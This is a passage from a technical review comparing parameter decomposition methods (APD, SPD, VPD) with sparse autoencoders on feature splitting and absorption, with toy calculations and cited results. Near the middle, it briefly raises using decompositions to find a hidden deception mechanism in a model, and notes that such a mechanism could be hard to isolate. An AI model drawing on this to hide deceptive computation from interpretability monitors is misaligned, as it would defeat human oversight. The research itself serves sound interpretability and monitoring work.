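The training loss doesn't count the total number of components either. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Sharkey why APD minimises the number of components per input and not the number overall. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6. The count per input is three, although there are six components in all. Sharkey replied that a small total is desirable, and that training should favor shared components because it averages over many inputs. Filan could not see which part of the loss would produce the sharing. They ended up attributing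 it instead to the way components are trained to imitate the network on each input. If both inputs really use the same part of the network, their components will move towards that part and so merge.

This explanation assumes that the network has definite mechanisms for the components to move towards. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about this. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that no decomposition is strictly right, because each one cuts a continuous object into discrete pieces. So the argument that parameter components avoid splitting needs a penalty on surplus components that applies whether or not a true set exists.

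### Components must add up to the weights

Braun and colleagues first argued that the faithfulness requirement penalizes splitting. Their example is a layer that applies a linear map to d-dimensional activations. A transcoder can keep lowering its loss on this layer by adding narrower latents. They argue that parameter components instead reach their lowest loss with one d-dimensional component, because adding more would stop the sum from matching the original weights. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the argument with d rank-one subcomponents in place of the single component, and report that it held in a toy network with an identity matrix in the middle.

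The 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, gives a simple example of splitting. Suppose its inputs have length 1 and point in every direction, and a transcoder may use only one latent per input. With eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, every input is within 22.5° of a latent, and the average squared error is 0.050. The error falls to 0.013 with 16 latents and 0.003 with 32, so each doubling cuts it to about a quarter without using more latents per input. More splitting therefore always reduces the transcoder's error, even though the layer does the same thing to every input.

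A parameter decomposition can split the same matrix into two rank-one subcomponents, one reading (1, 0) and the other reading (0, 1). Nearly every input needs both. To see whether more pieces would help, take eight directions u₁ to u₈, each of length 1 and spaced 22.5° apart over a half circle. Each gives a rank-one matrix u_k u_kᵀ, a splinter that reads the direction u_k and writes along the same direction. (A half circle is enough because u_k and −u_k give the same matrix.) The eight splinters add up to 4I, where I is the identity matrix, so each has to shrink to a quarter of its size to make the sum correct:

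¼ Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ = I

On the input u₁, the matching splinter now produces only a quarter of the correct output. Six of the other splinters supply the rest, and the one perpendicular to u₁ contributes nothing. An input that needed at most two pieces now needs seven, so the minimality loss goes up, which is the effect the proponents have in mind.

By the same reasoning, Sharkey expects APD to leave some computations whole. He told Filan that if a toy network rotates its activations partway through, every input uses all of the rotation, so APD should return the rotation as a single component. In networks trained on group multiplication, a kind of abstract arithmetic, he thought all mechanisms might be active all the time. APD would then return the original network, which he was willing to accept.

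### A lookup table that also adds up

The sum requirement is easy to evade. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that meets it and is still worthless. For every data point x, they make up a component θ_x whose weights produce the correct output for x. This component has causal importance 1 on x and 0 on everything else. They then add a final component that has importance 0 on every input and equals whatever is left over:

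θ_rest = θ − Σ_x θ_x

The components now sum exactly to θ, which stands for all the original weights. Each input needs only one component, and the output is perfect with all the others switched off. But the components form a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build it without examining the network's weights, and it wouldn't help predict what the network does on new inputs.

Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case in an appendix to the APD paper. In that case, each component is an expert network for one of the original network's tasks, and a final component again restores the sum. The case shows that the sum requirement alone cannot rule out splitting, although the paper's main text argues that it does.

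The trick also works on the identity matrix. At full size, the eight splinters add up to 4I, so adding a compensator equal to −3I brings the total to I. On the input u₁, the matching splinter returns exactly u₁ with everything else switched off, so one piece now does what previously took two. The same would work with eight hundred splinters and a larger compensator.

For each matrix, VPD puts such a remainder in what the paper calls a Δ-component, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Its causal importance is always 0, and a separate penalty keeps it small. The lookup table avoids this penalty because its compensator is an ordinary component, so the components sum exactly to the original weights.

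### Unneeded components must be removable in any combination

The compensator works only if it and the seven other splinters are switched on or off together. The ablation requirement doesn't allow that. In VPD's version, every set of components that includes the important ones must produce the correct output. The example has eight unimportant pieces on any input, which can be on or off in 256 combinations, and each can also be partly on. For the input u₁, some of the results are:

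| Pieces switched on besides the matching splinter | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | u₁ | 0 |
| The other seven splinters and the compensator | u₁ | 0 |
| The other seven splinters only | 4u₁ | 9 |
| The compensator only | −2u₁ | 9 |
| All eight, each at an independent random strength | u₁ on average | 1 on average |

A test that switched off all the unimportant pieces at once would check only the first row, and the splinters would pass. The output is four times the correct length when the other splinters are on and the compensator is off, and it is twice the correct length and points backwards when the compensator is the only unimportant piece left on.

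The figure in the last row comes from a short calculation. Each unimportant piece has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12. At full strength, splinter k adds a vector of length cos φ_k (ignoring its sign), where φ_k is the angle between u_k and the input, and the compensator adds one of length 3. These contributions cancel on average, so only the random variation remains:

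expected squared error = (Σ cos² φ_k + 3²) / 12 = (3 + 9) / 12 = 1

The correct output has length 1, so the typical error is as large as the output itself. The original split into two subcomponents has no such error. On any input, each subcomponent either has an importance of 1, so the masks don't change it, or reads zero and contributes nothing.

The error grows as the splitting gets finer. For n splinters, the expected squared error is (n/2)(n/2 − 1)/12, which is 0.17 for four splinters, 1 for eight, 4.7 for sixteen and 20 for thirty-two, while the saving never exceeds one piece per input. With only four splinters, the error is so small that a heavy weight on the minimality loss could still make the split worthwhile. The requirement therefore heavily penalizes fine splitting but doesn't strictly rule out splitting into a few pieces.

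This is the basis of the VPD paper's claim that the method avoids splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar example, in which a mechanism that should take two subcomponents splits into many, each matched to one activation from the training data. Random or adversarial masks also switch on many of the subcomponents marked as unimportant, so the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction. In the identity example, the combinations in the third and fourth rows of the table, which are the kind VPD's adversary searches for, give an error nine times the average under random masks.

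APD's training did not include this test, because it switched off every component outside the top k. In a purely linear layer, APD's gradient estimates would have exposed the compensator, because its estimated effect on the output is three times that of the matching splinter. But gradients measure only the effect of small changes. If an attention layer already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to the weights involved has almost no effect, while removing them may have a large one. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that an APD component could do something the original network does not, while components that were never switched on offset the difference in the sum. SPD's random masks prevent this, because any wrong contribution from an unneeded component will eventually disturb the output.

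The proponents also want the requirement so that explanations can be combined. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input. If the components are real mechanisms, using both sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. An analyst could then build up an account of the whole network from single examples. Splinters can't be combined in this way. On the input u₁, the splinters for u₁ and u₂ together produce a vector of length 1.89 that points 11° away from the correct one.

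### Splitting one needed subcomponent

The identity matrix has rank two, so splinters could reduce the number of pieces per input from two to one. Splitting a mechanism that already takes only one rank-one subcomponent can't reduce that number. One way to split it is into two halves that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in a footnote to the SPD paper why this raises the minimality loss. They compare a dictionary's penalty, which raises how strongly a latent fires to the power p, with SPD's penalty, which does the same to causal importance.

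With p = 2, a latent that fires at strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1. Two identical latents that split this activation fire at 0.5 each and have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so splitting lowers the penalty. If a subcomponent UVᵀ is cut into two halves, each equal to ½UVᵀ, removing either half would halve the output. Both halves therefore still have an importance of about 1, and the total penalty rises from 1 to 2. Dividing the contribution doesn't reduce causal importance because it measures whether a piece can be removed without changing the output, not how much the piece contributes.

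But the footnote is about duplicates that are active together. In feature splitting, the narrower units are usually active on different inputs, as the base64 latents are. One could imitate this with two full copies of UVᵀ, one marked as important in context A and the other in context B, plus a compensator of −UVᵀ. Only one piece is important on each input, so the minimality loss stays the same. On an input from context A, the copy for context B and the compensator run at independent random strengths, which adds an expected squared error of one-sixth of the squared output. The split therefore adds error without reducing the minimality loss, unless the contexts differ along a direction that the copies could read, in which case no compensator may be necessary.

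VPD's separate penalty on frequent use slightly favors such a split. It multiplies the number of times a subcomponent is important by the logarithm of one plus that number, so the total penalty for two subcomponents used 500 times each is about 10% lower than for one used 1,000 times. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because some rank-one subcomponents seemed to have merged two unrelated computations. For a single real mechanism to stay whole, the error from the masks has to outweigh this penalty.

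### How strictly the requirement holds

Training can try only a small share of the possible masks, and the resulting decomposition meets the requirement only in part. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and masked models. The adversary raised it to 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation and to about 25 with 160 steps. For comparison, the original model's average prediction error is 2.71 in the same units. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore change the output drastically.

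Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. Under superposition, unused pieces always produce a little interference, and an adversary can choose many whose small effects add up. Requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out decompositions that most people would consider correct. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations an analyst would perform, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much that is.

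This matters for the claim that VPD avoids splitting in principle. The argument against the lookup table is convincing because the lookup table's errors are very large. But a requirement loose enough to allow ordinary interference may also allow a split whose errors are no larger than that interference.

### Components stay within the network's architecture

A transcoder replaces part of the network with a much wider layer, often with a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that choosing a suitable replacement requires knowing in advance what form the network's computations take. Otherwise the replacement may learn a different internal structure, and they count feature splitting as an example. Parameter components are another way of writing the same weights, so any combination of them is a set of weights that the original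 network could have had.

Goodfire says on its web page about SPD that dictionary methods treat each layer's parameters as a black box. One of its researchers complains there that these methods reveal a lot about "the structure of the dataset" and much less about the model's computations. The base64 latents only partly support this complaint, because some of the distinctions they follow in the data also affect the model's predictions.

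Staying within the architecture does not by itself prevent splitting, because every splinter is an ordinary 2×2 matrix, and so is the compensator. The original layer applies the same matrix to every input, whereas in a decomposition, the network that predicts causal importance can select different components for each input. In VPD, this network is a transformer that reads the original model's activations from all layers at once. When only the selected components run, the combined system can do things that the original network cannot, much as a transcoder can. The ablation requirement removes most of this advantage, because the output must also be correct when the unselected components are on.

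Neither Goodfire nor Sharkey says that every dictionary must split features. Goodfire says newer designs, including cross-layer transcoders and Matryoshka SAEs, have shown promising results in reducing splitting. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that his criticism of SAEs does not necessarily apply to other variants. He also conceded that an SAE might have an ideal width at which its latents match what the network uses, but he saw no obvious way to find that width. He thought some groups of latents might need further splitting while others had already split too far.

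### What the proponents claim about each fault

The written claims are nearly all about splitting:

| Work | Claim about splitting | Reason given | Claim about absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD paper, Braun and colleagues | Defining features by the mechanisms they activate overcomes it | Components must sum to the weights | None |
| SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues | The approach suggests a solution, and a toy test supports this | Components must sum to the weights | None of its own |
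| VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues | VPD does not suffer from it "either in principle or in practice" | Unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination | None |
| Forum post on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues | VPD "does not seem to suffer" from its parameter-space counterpart | None beyond the paper's | None |

The strength of the claim varies even within the VPD paper. Its list of contributions claims only that VPD shows less splitting than transcoders. The practical half of the claim rests on an experiment in which the group supplied more subcomponents and counted how many the decomposition used. In the forum post's usage, "splitting" means that the number used grows with the number available. A footnote to the post mentions that the SPD paper had shown something similar to splitting when the minimality loss was weighted too heavily. The group attributes this to a mathematical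 bug that allowed negative causal importances.

The APD and SPD papers barely discuss absorption. The APD paper cites Chanin and colleagues' absorption study only to support the view that sparsity may be a poor stand-in for interpretability, and the SPD paper cites it as evidence of feature splitting. Sharkey discussed absorption in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he called it a "pathological" case of splitting. In his example, a small SAE has a latent for words that begin with E, while a larger one has a latent for "elephant" and another for all the remaining E-words. He said there was no need to separate "elephant" and no obvious way to stop an SAE from doing it. His answer implies that avoiding splitting also avoids absorption, but he didn't argue for this separately.

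That step is doubtful because absorption occurred in Chanin and colleagues' toy model even without spare latents. Absorption could therefore still occur if the number of components is limited or stops growing.

In a conversation with Filan, Sharkey discussed why an SAE's latents for related concepts, such as Einstein and Munich, tend to point in similar directions. He hypothesized that the network later applies the same "German computation" to all of them. If so, a component for that computation would be in use whenever one of the specific concepts was present, which is how an unabsorbed parent unit behaves. Sharkey offered this to explain the similar directions, not as evidence about absorption.

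The ablation requirement could supply the missing argument. If the component for "starts with S" counted as unimportant on the word "short" because a more specific component carried the same information, random masks would often switch the general component back on. Both components would then write that information, making the output too long, just as the extra splinters do. None of the three papers makes this argument.

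## The case that components have a splitting problem of their own

The claim that parameter decomposition avoids splitting is mainly that supplying more subcomponents should not produce more mechanisms. But the analyst also chooses the training penalties, the data, and the rule that groups subcomponents into components. These choices may determine how large a component is, so one analyst might find a single mechanism where another finds five. Few outsiders have examined this possibility, and most of the evidence for it comes from limitations reported by the method's developers.

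The practical advice in the VPD paper suggests that components have a splitting problem of their own. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the number of subcomponents supplied is "not extremely sensitive" as long as it is large enough, but that the weight of the minimality loss is one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, reconstruction suffers, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. If the weight of a separate penalty on frequent use is too low, the result tends to be fewer subcomponents, each doing several unrelated things.

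### Why minimality can merge unrelated circuits

The minimality loss counts how many subcomponents each token needs, but not how much each subcomponent does. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits that the network never uses on the same token. If one subcomponent can hold both, it adds one unit to the loss on every token where the network uses either circuit. Two separate subcomponents would add the same amount, so the minimality loss gives no reason to separate them. If the network occasionally used both circuits on the same token, merging them would give a lower minimality loss.

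Two circuits fit into one rank-one piece when they share a read direction or a write direction. With a shared read direction V, for example:

U₁Vᵀ + U₂Vᵀ = (U₁ + U₂)Vᵀ

Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a hand-built network in which many small circuits overlap like this. The network runs exactly one of them on each input. Its neurons form blocks, and each circuit has a unique pair of blocks. The data alternates between the two blocks from one layer to the next. At each step, a large negative offset turns off every block except the one that should receive the data, so the circuits don't interfere with each other.

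Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share origin or target neurons. In a simpler example with eight blocks of one neuron each, the weights between the blocks form an 8×8 grid with one number per circuit. All eight circuits that start from the third neuron read the same direction, so the third column of the grid is a rank-one matrix. One can therefore split the grid into eight columns or 64 single entries, and every input needs only one piece either way.

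The ablation requirement doesn't distinguish between the two splits either. Both meet it perfectly, although one has eight times as many pieces as the other. When one circuit is running, the other seven in its column write only into silenced blocks, so removing them makes no difference.

The construction is artificial, and Gibson says it doesn't directly extend to networks that run several circuits at once. But the VPD group saw signs of similar merging in some of its decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when it pointed strongly against it.

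### The penalty on frequent use

VPD's frequency penalty, which makes one busy subcomponent cost more than two that share its work, exists to break up such merged pieces. If N is the number of tokens in a training batch and n_c is the number of tokens on which subcomponent c is important, the penalty is

frequency loss = (1/N) Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c)

When importances lie between 0 and 1, n_c is the sum of |g|^p over the batch, as in the minimality loss.

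The group trained with batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. For a subcomponent that is important on half of them, compared with two that are each important on a quarter, the losses are:

| | Uses of each subcomponent | Minimality loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, half of the tokens | 16,384 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 |
| Two subcomponents, a quarter each | 8,192 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5 |

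The minimality loss is the same in both rows, but the frequency loss falls by 0.5. In general, dividing a subcomponent that is important on a share f of tokens into k parts that are important equally often lowers the frequency loss by about f log₂ k. If all 64 ping-pong circuits are equally common, separating them lowers the frequency loss from 12 to 9.

These differences are small in the full training loss, where the minimality loss has a weight of 0.0002 and the frequency loss 0.0001. The combined penalty in the table falls from 0.00080 to 0.00075. Batch size also matters because n_c is a raw count. Doubling the batch raises the penalty for each use by about 0.0001 unless the analyst lowers the minimality weight to compensate.

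Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. A rounding error in a subcomponent does more total damage the more often the network uses that subcomponent, so a full description of the network must specify frequently used subcomponents more precisely. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. But they say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice. They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and regard finding one as an open problem.

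### Whether the penalty also splits real mechanisms

The frequency penalty is the same whether a subcomponent that activates often contains two unrelated circuits or one general mechanism. On its own, the penalty would favor dividing any subcomponent until each piece activated on a single token. A similar pressure leads sparse dictionaries to split features.

The group answers that the ablation requirement prevents this. For example, under random masks, splitting a mechanism into two full copies and a compensator causes an expected squared error of one-sixth of the mechanism's squared output.

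A short calculation suggests that this error outweighs the gain. If training marked the whole mechanism as unimportant, random masks would weaken it and cause an expected squared error of one-third of its squared output. Training will mark the mechanism as important only if that error would add more to the loss than the penalty for marking it, which is at least 0.0003 per use at the weights above. If the reconstruction loss is proportional to the squared error, the error from the copies adds at least half that amount, or 0.00015 per use. The gain is only about 0.0001, so the split would raise the total loss.

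But some splits need no compensator. Suppose a mechanism responds to opening brackets by reading a direction v, which is present for all of them, and writing U. Round brackets have the activation v + a and square brackets v + b, where v, a and b are perpendicular and of length 1. The directions a and b never appear on any other token. Now split the read direction in two:

V₁ = (v + a − b)/2

V₂ = (v − a + b)/2

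These add up to v, so the two pieces UV₁ᵀ and UV₂ᵀ add up to the original mechanism. V₁ gives 1 on a round bracket and V₂ gives 0, and the values are swapped on a square bracket. The piece that gives 0 contributes nothing, so its mask can take any value without changing the output. The minimality loss stays the same and the frequency loss falls. VPD's training loss therefore favours separate subcomponents for round and square brackets, even though the network handles both in the same way. With more types of bracket, each with its own direction, the mechanism can be split into more pieces in the same way.

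This split is not obviously a mistake. The frequency penalty is meant to separate the ping-pong circuits that share a target neuron, and those circuits also differ only in their inputs. The training loss can't be used to distinguish a general mechanism with several kinds of input from several circuits with a common output, so an analyst who wants to treat the two cases differently needs another criterion.

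In real networks, the directions that distinguish a general mechanism's inputs can also occur on other inputs, and the ablation requirement can then keep the mechanism whole. If the direction a also appeared on closing round brackets, for example, V₁ would read ½ there and V₂ would read −½. These readings cancel when both pieces are fully on, but not under random masks, so the split would cause errors on closing brackets.

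The decomposed language model has examples that fit both views. One pair of subcomponents, in the query and key matrices of an attention layer, directs attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found them causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The frequency penalty is highest for subcomponents that are important this often, yet it did not split them.

The group traced how the model closes an angle bracket and found that nine subcomponents of a single matrix were involved at the opening bracket. Two of them belong to a component for left angle brackets, while others also respond to curly braces, quotation marks or delimiters in general. The group notes that many of the model's subcomponents seem to deal with closing delimiters, and suggests that this is one of the few tasks simple enough for a small model to do well. The frequency penalty could also have produced some of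 this variety. Rerunning the decomposition with different penalty strengths would help show whether it did, but the paper's main test of splitting varied only the number of subcomponents supplied.

### How the choice of data changes the pieces

Vigouroux and Sharkey show how much a decomposition can depend on the data. They decomposed the same four-layer model as VPD, but looked only for the mechanisms behind two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They found 77 subcomponents in use, whereas the same two prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition.

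They attribute part of the gap to merging. Suppose two subcomponents are always active together on the chosen data, with constant readings c₁ and c₂. The pair then always writes the same vector, c₁U₁ + c₂U₂, which a single rank-one piece can also write. Detecting that there are two subcomponents would require other data, on which the readings vary independently.

The SPD paper's toy network with an identity matrix in the middle shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered only a rank-one slice of the identity matrix when they targeted one of the network's five input features, but recovered all of it when they targeted three. They advise choosing data that "splits the components of interest at the desired granularity", so the analyst partly decides how large a component is.

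This is a weaker objection to VPD than to the targeted method. VPD uses a broad sample of the model's training text, which is a natural choice and gives most pairs of subcomponents a chance to appear separately. The targeted results are also fairly consistent with one another, since 69 of the 77 subcomponents had a strong match in at least one of the two single-prompt decompositions. But training text has gaps too, and two mechanisms that always appear together in it may still appear separately when people use the model.

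The pieces may even depend on how one writes down the weights. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, guydar looks at the gated MLP in Llama models, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the input and a gate between 0 and 1. One can therefore see the layer as a decomposition of a simpler layer without gates, with one piece per neuron. The pieces add up correctly only if one writes the simpler layer in an expanded form, so whether a decomposition counts as faithful depends on the notation. guydar also doubts that requiring the pieces to add up to the weights is a very strong constraint by itself. The notes are informal and report no experiments, but the VPD paper leaves the question of notation open, since VPD takes the network's existing matrices as given.

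### Circuits that the network always uses together

Ablation can separate two circuits only if the network sometimes uses one without the other. Take circuits A and B in the same matrix, with different read and write directions. A correct split has one piece for each. A mixed split has two pieces that each contain some of both, so a token that uses either circuit needs both pieces. If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of tokens that use each circuit, the average number of pieces per token is

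correct split: P(A) + P(B)

mixed split: 2 × P(A or B)

The number of pieces the correct split saves per token equals the share of tokens that use exactly one of the two circuits. If the network uses each circuit on 99% of tokens, independently of the other, the correct split saves about 0.02 pieces per token. It saves the same amount if each circuit is used independently on 1% of tokens. The minimality loss can therefore favour the correct split in principle even when both circuits are used often, although the saving is only 1% of the total number of pieces used in the first case, compared with 50% in the second. If the network uses A and B on exactly the same tokens, however, the correct split saves nothing, so the minimality loss does not favour it.

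The identity matrix in the toy network is an example. Every input uses the whole matrix, and VPD's predecessor returns two subcomponents that are always active. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the values of such subcomponents meaningless, because they only have to add up to the original matrix. Treating the pair as one component is correct here, since an identity matrix is a single operation. But two unrelated operations that always run together would show the same pattern of activity.

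This could make the method less useful for monitoring. Sharkey hopes that a decomposition might isolate a mechanism for deception. If later training made such a mechanism active on nearly every token, along with the circuits for ordinary planning, the mechanism could be hard to separate from those circuits.

Minimality causes a different problem when either of two mechanisms can do the same job alone. The decomposition can then mark one as unimportant, even though the network is running both. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that each learned to do the copying. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in a decomposition of the language model's handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages. An analyst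 who deleted only the subcomponents marked as important might leave a working duplicate behind.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

In toy models, the researchers knew which subcomponents belonged together in one component, and Bushnaq and colleagues left an automatic method for later work in the SPD paper. The VPD paper introduces one. It groups subcomponents so as to minimise a description length:

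cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i is important, and rᵢ is the group's total rank, which for this purpose is the number of its members. log₂ k is the number of bits needed to say which group is in use, and α rᵢ is the length of the description of what the group contains. Larger groups take fewer bits to name but need longer descriptions, and the analyst sets the balance through α.

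Two subcomponents that are always important together belong in one group for any α. If they are important on s tokens, their description length is 2s(log₂ k + α) when they are separate and s(log₂ k + 2α) when they are merged, which is shorter by s log₂ k. The clustering step therefore can't separate circuits that always run together either.

When they overlap only partly, α decides. Let q be the probability that one is important, given that the other is. For two equally busy subcomponents and a large number of groups, Bushnaq and colleagues show that merging lowers the cost if

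α < [q / (1 − q)] × (log₂ k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, roughly the number of subcomponents in use in the language model, this gives:

| α | Overlap q above which two subcomponents merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 94% |

Two subcomponents that coincide 20% of the time count as one mechanism at α = 1 but as two at α = 10. The group chose α with a threshold for this overlap in mind, but it did not test different values carefully and says that its components may not be the best possible grouping.

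The algorithm has two other limits. It compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, as the query and key parts of an attention mechanism often do. It also runs after training, so training tests whether each subcomponent can be removed separately, even if two of them turn out to form a single component that one would only remove whole. This makes the ablation requirement stricter than necessary.

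The group rarely used the clusters in its analyses, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. That makes the choice of α less important for its published results. But it also means that the claim about splitting concerns rank-one subcomponents, while the clusters, which are meant to correspond to whole mechanisms, depend on α, which nobody has studied closely. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it quite possible that a network has no single set of true mechanisms and allows a range of equally good decompositions.

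### How far the decomposition meets the ablation requirement

Since the penalties and the clustering leave so much open, the ablation requirement has to do most of the work of preventing splits. The decomposition falls further short of it the longer the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these KL divergences from the original model's predictions on 128 sequences of 512 tokens:

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence |
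|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masks have made the model far worse than random guessing. The group calls the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at that point and expects that better training could improve it substantially.

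It does not aim for complete robustness, however, because even unused circuits interfere slightly with the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift some output by 0.001, up or down at random. These shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. An adversary that removes every circuit with a downward effect leaves about 5,000 upward shifts, which add up to 5. This makes the output badly wrong, even though the network was not using any of these circuits in a meaningful sense. Requiring robustness to such an adversary would force the decomposition to call nearly every circuit important on every input.

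Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such failures matter little in practice, because the damaging masks are finely tuned to the noise on one input. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents used for biology, and that mask would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text.

This is a good argument against expecting complete robustness, but it doesn't fully account for the results in the table. The group made the adversary use the same settings for every sequence in the batch to stop it from exploiting noise on single inputs. An average divergence of 40 over 128 sequences is therefore hard to explain as the result of tuning those settings to one sequence. Some of the divergence may still come from interference that happens to be similar across many texts, and some may come from components that don't match the network's real mechanisms,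 including fragments of mechanisms that training has split.

Finding out how much comes from each would require a network whose interference is known in advance. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet tested in such a network whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit's logic from interference. Until someone does, the acceptable level of robustness is another setting the analyst has to choose.

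## The case that dictionaries can be repaired or that splitting is a choice of resolution

Many researchers who work with sparse dictionaries accept that latents split and absorb one another, but do not see this as a reason to switch to decomposing weights. Some change the training so that these faults largely disappear. Others consider splitting harmless or even useful, because dictionaries of different widths show the same concepts at different levels of detail.

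### Nested dictionaries

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It is a single dictionary whose latents have a fixed order. Training sets several cut-offs in that order, and the latents before each cut-off have to rebuild the activation without help from the rest:

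loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the last cut-off includes the whole dictionary. A limit on the number of active latents keeps the code sparse, and a small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing. The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training favours using them for broad, common concepts, while later latents contribute only to reconstructions that use more latents and can specialise.

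The parent and child from the proof about absorption show why this protects the parent. The parent appears on 10% of tokens, the child on 2%, and δ is the degree of absorption. Suppose a cut-off falls between the two latents, so the smaller dictionary contains only the parent latent. On a token with both concepts, it produces (1 − δ)f₁, which has a squared error of 1 + δ². The 1 comes from the missing child, which the smaller dictionary can't represent anyway, and the δ² comes from absorption. If the sparsity penalty counts once, absorption changes the total loss by

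0.02 × (δ² − λδ)

This is lowest at δ = λ/2. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best δ is 0.05, compared with 1 in an ordinary dictionary.

The protection depends on where the cut-offs are. If a parent and its child both lie between the same two cut-offs, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as before. This may explain why, in Bussmann and colleagues' own tests, a version with three nested dictionaries had more absorption than the standard version with five, while a version with ten had slightly less. But the version with ten was significantly worse at preserving the language model's predictions.

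### How much the repair helps

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the smallest nested dictionary containing 2,048. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a whole batch, so that the number of active latents can vary from token to token. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

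| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train. Its poorer reconstruction is hard to avoid, because absorption and splitting let an SAE reconstruct more with fewer active latents. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the training loss, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased.

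They also give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

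Although Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, the evidence suggests that their latents match the network's concepts better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests dictionaries on artificial data whose true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best of the five designs tested, despite explaining the variance poorly. The design has also spread to larger models. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use a Matryoshka loss and cover Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

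*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes "hard" absorption, in which the parent latent does not fire, from "soft" absorption, in which it fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Matryoshka training reduces hard absorption but leaves dictionaries vulnerable to soft absorption. The calculation above also predicts a weakened parent latent under an L1 penalty, since the best δ is small but not zero. The remaining absorption would mainly mislead analysts who rely on how strongly a latent fires rather than just whether it fires.

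Nesting also causes hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated concepts together. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents, and the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design. In the parent and child example, the smaller dictionary has no latent for the child, so its error is lower if the parent latent writes a little of the child's direction every time it fires. If the parent latent always fires at strength 1 and both reconstructions have equal weight, the error is lowest when it writes 11% of the child's direction. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from what the parent latent reads, while hedging adds some of it, so the two errors can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* uses this to tune the weights of the nested losses. On Gemma-2-2B, a multiplier of around 0.75 between levels gave less splitting than either a standard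 Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE.

### Tied weights and other repairs

A simpler change, requiring each latent to read and write the same direction, removes absorption in toy models. Absorption requires these directions to differ, because the parent latent subtracts the child's direction when it reads but must not write that subtraction, or it would distort tokens where the parent appears alone. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder makes this impossible unless δ = 0. In the toy model with four features, an SAE with tied weights recovered all four, even though one appeared only together with another. It also recovered ten features packed into nine dimensions, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

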